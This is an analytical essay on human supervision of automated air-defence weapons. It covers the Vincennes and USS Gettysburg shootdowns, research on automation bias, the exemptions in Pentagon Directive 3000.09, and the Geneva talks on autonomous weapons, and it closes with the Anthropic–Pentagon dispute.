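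Critics place more of the blame on the ship's conduct before the airliner appeared. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, later wrote that the Vincennes had behaved aggressively throughout its time in the Gulf. Fogarty found that it entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, though he judged the engagement lawful under the Navy's rules. If the critics are right, the captain helped create the pressure that Crowe cited to excuse him.

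The government's first account also made the shooting look more reasonable than it was. Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor, but the investigation contradicted him on all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Nobody in the Navy faced disciplinary action.

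### Ding's case against the software

Ding starts his explanation more than a decade earlier, when the contractor RCA was designing Aegis. In *Machine Failing* he argues that the US military usually bought software by a "waterfall" process, in which officials wrote the requirements, a contractor built the system, and sailors or soldiers tried it only near the end. He thinks this makes accidents more likely because designers produce confusing displays, miss hazards that users would have noticed, and find it too expensive to fix the hazards that late tests reveal.

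Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. RCA left the feature out, so operators had to mentally compare altitudes from different moments. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements was a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

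The official investigation supports Ding's point about the display. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended adding it, and Crowe suggested an "ascending" or "descending" label. Fogarty also wanted the IFF gate to follow the selected aircraft. Ding also cites an audit that the General Accounting Office researched before the shootdown and published three weeks after it. The auditors found that Aegis crews could often work out the direction, timing and type of threat in a test beforehand.

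Ding also discusses a theory about track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. When the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, Aegis merged the two records and kept 4131. Soon afterwards, 4474 went to an American aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the altitude of the wrong plane, which by some accounts was descending to land on a carrier.

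The tapes give this theory mixed support. Crew members remembered a speed of about 445 knots, which is much closer to the distant aircraft's 448 than to the airliner's 380. But 4474 seems to have disappeared from the system by the time Rogers began to hear false altitudes.

Ding shows that the design made a mistake easier, but he has less evidence that the waterfall process caused the poor design, and he depends heavily on Jaffe's memories for that claim. The missing indicator also cannot explain why the adviser did not look at his console at all. Even without it, two glances a few seconds apart would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

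Ding cites the flight-planning software used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul as a positive example. Its developers had worked closely with users from the start, and they fixed an overload within 12 hours. He concedes that this was a single operation in which an error would have done much less harm than a mistaken missile launch.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Thirty-six years later another Aegis cruiser mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, and this time some of its equipment was faulty. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile struck and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos*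 (2025).

The strike group had attacked the Houthis in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had retaliated with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected. The Gettysburg's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift in the combat information centre did not know about the IFF fault, so the returning jets appeared to be unknown contacts. The crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

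Other safeguards were also weak. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was not working properly. The Gettysburg was responsible for coordinating the strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had not taken part in planning that day's strikes. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire.

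As on the Vincennes, a person decided to fire. The investigators held that the captain was wrong to shoot, given all the information available to him. They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team had failed to help him recover. People elsewhere in the strike group also had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to findings quoted by Task & Purpose.

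The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis. An officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", not only cruisers. Yet U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, attributes the shootdown to poor training, backup and cohesion and does not mention the faulty equipment. Ding makes a similar complaint about the Vincennes report, which mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never RCA.

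### Testing for automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong cue, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert, which they call an error of omission.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to a machine, using 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

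*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's assumption that members of the public would do the task much as military personnel would.

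Military education may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and they took the test at least two years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also students answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, and they were under no threat. The result is encouraging about future officers, but it is weak evidence of how a crew tired from a long watch would behave.

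Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This finding is more worrying for air defence, because a Patriot crew that sees the computer get the answer right in drill after drill has less and less reason to check it.

The 2003 Patriot shootdowns fit the pattern of errors of commission, because soldiers acted on the computer's false missile tracks. But even soldiers free of bias might have fired on the Tornado, since they had little other evidence to check.

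Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias. The supervisor did put too much weight on one IFF reading, but the rest of the crew trusted their colleagues over accurate data on their own screens. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin treat the case as the reverse of automation bias and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The investigation contradicts that claim about identification. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and an operator had labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy". Aegis data showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but the crew had to work out what it was.

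The Gettysburg crew's mistake was closer to an error of omission. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. With IFF broken, the lack of a friendly reply was almost no evidence that the aircraft was hostile, but the crew treated it as evidence and fired.

### What supervision requires

Hawley concluded from his work on Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. A supervisor who does not understand how the computer classifies tracks has no basis for rejecting its classifications, and so approves them all. Hawley adds that people are bad at monitoring a screen through long uneventful periods and then intervening within seconds. On this view, requiring human approval provides little protection unless the supervisor can recognise a doubtful case.

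The claim that poor training turns supervision into automation describes Patriot in 2003 well, but it needs a qualification for Aegis, because an inexperienced officer on the Vincennes slowed the launch. Poor training has that effect only when the system selects a target for the crew to approve, and it leads to different mistakes when people supply the target themselves.

Hawley does not put all the blame on training, either, and on this he and Ding largely agree. After 2003 he worked on an Army review that began by examining the vigilance of Patriot crews and ended by warning against blaming them too much. The review traced many apparent human failures to design decisions made years earlier. Hawley recalled one early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

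### Two services, two habits

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that the Army leaned towards trusting the machine in its use of Patriot, while the Navy leaned towards keeping decisions with people in its use of Aegis. Scharre likewise contrasts Patriot crews who handed their judgement to the computer with Aegis crews who used automation to carry out their captain's intentions. Montgomery's interviews with Aegis operators support this account of the Navy.

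The comparison shows that two organisations can give similar technology very different amounts of authority, but not that the Navy's way is safer overall. Patriot's two shootdowns in 2003 killed three people, while a single decision by an Aegis captain killed 290. Keeping the decision with a person protects against false targets from the computer, but not against a crew that misidentifies an aircraft.

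The Gettysburg incident further weakens the case for the Navy, because a person was in charge of firing and the crew still shot at its own side. But it was only one incident in a long campaign. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023. These figures do not include the number of Aegis engagements, so they cannot be fairly compared with Patriot's error rate in 2003.

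The shootdown shows how much the Navy's approach depends on preparation. A captain can overrule a faulty display only if his crew knows the equipment is unreliable, knows which friendly aircraft are still in the air, and is willing to speak up.

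## What these systems are a precedent for

Defensive weapons have shaped the rules for other autonomous weapons, most directly in the United States. Pentagon policy makes supervised missile defence easier to approve than most weapons that choose their own targets. American diplomats use similar examples to argue against a treaty that would require human control, while critics see the decades of use as a warning.

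### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a weapon before formal development starts. A second panel of three must approve it before forces receive it.

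Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, reprints the revised text with notes on the changes. He led the working group that drafted the original. A defensive weapon can skip the senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence against attempted time-critical or saturation attacks.
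- It protects either a fixed installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

The weapon must still pass testing and the ordinary acquisition process. It must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the directive requires of every weapon it covers.

The 2023 revision widened the exemption in two ways. The 2012 text required people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text also allows networked defence, in which the weapon is somewhere else. The second change exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, whether or not the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack. Scharre points out that the Pentagon could now put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval.

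The conditions do not address some of what went wrong in Iraq, and a Patriot battery guarding a base in 2003 would have met them. They count an aircraft as materiel even with a crew inside, and they do not mention how many friendly aircraft are in the area.

The exemption also depends on how the department intends to use a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons could run fully autonomously, and policy alone keeps them semi-autonomous. A new order could therefore change their status without new engineering.

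Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how well the senior review works. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the risks.

The directive may have changed again since 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews. The deadline was 3 September, but it is not publicly clear whether the department has issued the update, so the conditions above are those of 2023. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm.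 He added that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident to make the United States lose access to bases abroad. In July a Senate panel approved a bill that would write requirements for human judgment into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Hegseth has issued guidance to speed up the purchase and fielding of counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many of these weapons could fit the exemption, since they protect bases and ships from fast or massed attacks.

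### Scharre's measure of risk

Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) counts at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons of this kind. He takes their long use as evidence that militaries can manage autonomy within narrow bounds. The weapons shoot at objects and stay close to the people they protect, who can switch them off.

He is much less confident about weapons without those bounds, for a reason he sets out in his 2016 report on operational risk. There he measures the danger of an autonomous weapon by the damage it could do between going wrong and coming back under a person's control. As a rough formula:

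damage = engagements per minute × minutes until someone stops it × harm per engagement

A Phalanx magazine holds about 1,550 rounds, so at 75 rounds a second the gun can fire for only about 20 seconds before it is empty, even if nobody intervenes.

Israel's Harpy is a drone with a warhead. It searches for enemy radars on its own and dives into one when it finds it. Scharre writes that it can stay up for about two and a half hours and cover about 500 kilometres. If we assume its sensor covers a strip two kilometres wide, it can search about 1,000 square kilometres.

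| | Phalanx with an alert supervisor | Harpy-type weapon out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a person can stop it | About 2 seconds | Up to 2.5 hours |
| Area in which it can pick a target | About 7 km² | About 1,000 km² |
| Damage in that time | Up to 150 rounds | One strike per weapon |
| If 50 weapons share a fault | 50 crews can each switch off a gun | Up to 50 wrong strikes |

The last row matters most to Scharre. Copies of the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas human soldiers usually make mistakes individually. He warns of mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack friendly forces before anyone understands why.

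Scharre's measure works less well for Patriot. It assumes that the supervisor notices the error, but in the 2003 shootdowns the crews believed the false tracks. They needed longer to discover the mistake than the whole engagement lasted, so being able to abort did not help. Harm per engagement also varies greatly. One Patriot missile can destroy an airliner, so a supervised battery near a busy air route could do more damage with one shot than a Harpy over an empty desert. The measure therefore favours weapons with short range, small effects and easily seen errors, rather than supervised weapons in general. That description fits Phalanx far better than Patriot.

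### Bode and Watts on the loss of human control

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over any use of force, but they disagree on what it requires. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, collects several official wordings. Forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the wording in British policy is "appropriate human oversight".

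Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already weakened the standard of meaningful human control. In their 2021 study, they catalogued 28 air defence systems from open sources, recorded which steps of the engagement each one automates, and examined well-known accidents. They concluded that operators had moved from active control to a passive role. In their view, control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and can question the machine's choice. Crews often lack all of this, most obviously when they have only seconds to decide.

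States bought these systems, trained crews to use them, and treated a few seconds of supervision as normal without ever debating whether it was enough. The study's larger claim is that this practice shapes norms, the shared expectations about what conduct is acceptable, by setting a low standard that states can then apply to other weapons. Bode and Watts also criticise the diplomatic debate for leaving out existing air defence systems.

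American diplomacy provides some evidence for this. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the US position that the human judgment required varies with the system and the mission. For example, a defensive counter-drone system in a high-threat environment may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a city. A defensive weapon therefore helps to justify a flexible standard for all weapons. But the example also implies that the loitering munition needs more human input, so accepting Phalanx does not commit anyone to accepting weapons that target people. The 2023 directive makes a similar distinction, since its exemption does not cover targeting people.

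The study's method also has limits. Its catalogue of 28 systems is built from public descriptions, which show what the systems can do but not how crews routinely set them. US Navy crews, for example, normally set Aegis so that it cannot fire until a person acts. Accident cases cannot supply error rates either, because inquiries don't cover the thousands of hours in which crews correctly left airliners alone.

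A stronger objection is that human control can make the outcome worse. The crew of USS Stark kept their Phalanx in standby, and 37 sailors died. On USS Vincennes, people made the wrong identification and decided to fire. In January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators said the crew had failed to realign the unit after moving it, and that the operator fired without approval from the command centre. A stricter human check might have saved the aircraft, but so might a machine that corrected its own alignment.

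Bode and Watts have a good answer to part of this. They do not argue that a person's presence makes a weapon safe, and a captain who acts on false reports lacks the understanding they require. The Vincennes case is consistent with their standard, but it is poor evidence for their explanation because the crew's confusion did not come from a machine taking over their judgment. Their case is strongest for Patriot in 2003, where the Army had taught soldiers to trust the computer and had given them little else to check.

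### Where the analogy holds

The comparison with newer weapons depends on five differences. Patriot in Iraq belongs in the middle column because it already operated outside some of the conditions that make Phalanx manageable.

| | Phalanx at sea | Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Drone hunting people over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended target | Missiles | Missiles | People |
| Area | A few km² around the ship | Tens of kilometres around the battery | Hundreds of km² or more |
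| Time | Seconds per engagement | Seconds per engagement, days of continuous running | Hours or days of searching |
| Surroundings | Mostly open sea | 41,000 friendly flights in 30 days | Towns, roads and farms |
| Target criteria | Written rules | Written rules | Often learned from examples |

How far these systems serve as a precedent depends most on the target. Few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a warship, so speed and course are strong evidence that an object is a missile. No similar measurement identifies a lawful human target. The laws of war protect a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian may carry a rifle. Mistakes are also more serious when the target is a person, because a needless shot kills someone rather than wasting an interceptor on a falling rocket.

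Area and time are closely linked. A ship's crew can write its rules for one stretch of water and update them when the ship moves. A weapon that searches for days will meet conditions that nobody foresaw at launch. Even a weapon that stays in one place can fail after running for a long time, as Patriot did at Dhahran after its clock error had grown over 100 hours.

The record most clearly supports crowded surroundings as a source of risk. In Iraq, Patriot's error rate was tiny, but there were so many friendly flights that errors made up a large share of its shots. Over a town, the weapon would have to correctly ignore an even larger number of people and vehicles. Open sea reduces the problem but does not remove it, since USS Jarrett's gun still hit the Missouri.

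The older systems offer the least guidance on learned software. After the Tornado's loss, the British board could name the criterion that had misclassified the jet and say how to narrow it. A neural network learns its criteria from examples and stores them as millions or billions of numbers, so investigators may be unable to find a single rule to correct. Aegis doctrine statements can also interact unpredictably, but a crew can read them. Under the 2023 directive, the relevant personnel should be able to audit and explain the technology, but the directive's exemption for local defence does not distinguish written rules from learned software.

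CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A reviewer would then examine the targeting software even if the gun or missile it directs had been in service for forty years.

All five differences favour the defensive weapons, so their successes are weak evidence of how a drone that hunts people would perform. Their failures are better evidence, because if crews misread their screens and trusted bad tracks when the target was a missile and the rules were written down, there is little reason to expect fewer mistakes in a harder task. Time pressure, one cause of those failures, may not apply to drones. Missile defence leaves seconds for a decision because the attacker sets the pace. A drone looking for a parked truck can usually wait while a person checks the picture, provided it has a working radio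 link. Being able to wait also removes the best argument for letting it fire without human approval.

### The precedent in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft as of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode fits that functional description.

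Other proposals would exclude these systems. In a 2018 working paper, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it meant, including that people could not terminate them once they had started and that they could learn and expand their own abilities. No system described here has either property. The definition therefore determines whether new rules would cover existing air defences or leave them as examples of acceptable weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states still have no agreed definition.

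A broad definition need not lead to a ban. In 2023 the expert group agreed on measures that include training operators and limiting a weapon's types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Phalanx already meets most of these measures.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar approach in its 2021 position, which defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include air defence weapons. It recommends bans only on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. For the rest, it proposes limits on targets, area and duration, as well as human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. It also suggests restricting use to places without civilians. Ships at sea can usually meet that limit, but C-RAM in Baghdad and Iron Dome near Israeli towns operate above civilians because civilians are among those they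 protect. A treaty that copied the suggestion literally would need an exception for such systems.

At the March 2026 session, over 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters and that a fixed standard could restrict legitimate weapons. The second point has some merit for missile defence, where requiring approval of each shot could leave a ship defenceless, but it does not justify the same flexibility for weapons whose use can wait for human approval.

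The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, choosing that word after some objected to "negotiate". The instrument may not be legally binding. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the Guardian, attributes the weaker mandate to Russian opposition during an all-night session. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that the next stage should be to work out which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states can regulate. Defensive systems would almost certainly be in the regulated group, but states have yet to settle how far a weapon may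 differ from them and still belong there.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic concerns a very different kind of software. Arms Control Today reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in a federal appeals court and sued in federal court in California.

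The long service of Phalanx and Aegis does not show whether a general-purpose model is reliable enough to choose targets. Those systems compare a few measured quantities with limits that people set, and engineers can test them against known types of missile. Claude is a large learned model that accepts almost any text or image, so testers can cover only a small sample of the situations it might meet. The two systems' record does weaken the claim that no machine should ever fire without human approval, but Anthropic's restriction concerned what its own models should do.

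The Lieber Institute writes that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy requirements for human control. That safeguard weakens if the policy does, and a White House memorandum ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 a few months later, in June. The memorandum also bars suppliers from withdrawing a deployed model on their own initiative, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. If the new directive is looser, a company whose contract relies on it may have little say over the result.

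### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

An accident can enter this debate before anyone knows its cause. After three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, commentators linked the losses to automation before reports pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot.

The cause has not been publicly established. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that Congressional Research Service data listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also cites sources who call the losses a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident. Friendly fire could have come from a missile battery or a fighter pilot, and no published finding identifies which one fired.

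If a pilot shot down the jets, the case is another human misidentification, with no direct bearing on automated air defence. If a battery did, investigators would still have to establish its mode, what its computer had reported, and whether a person approved the launches. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". CENTCOM is still investigating that incident and has not said whether automation played a part.
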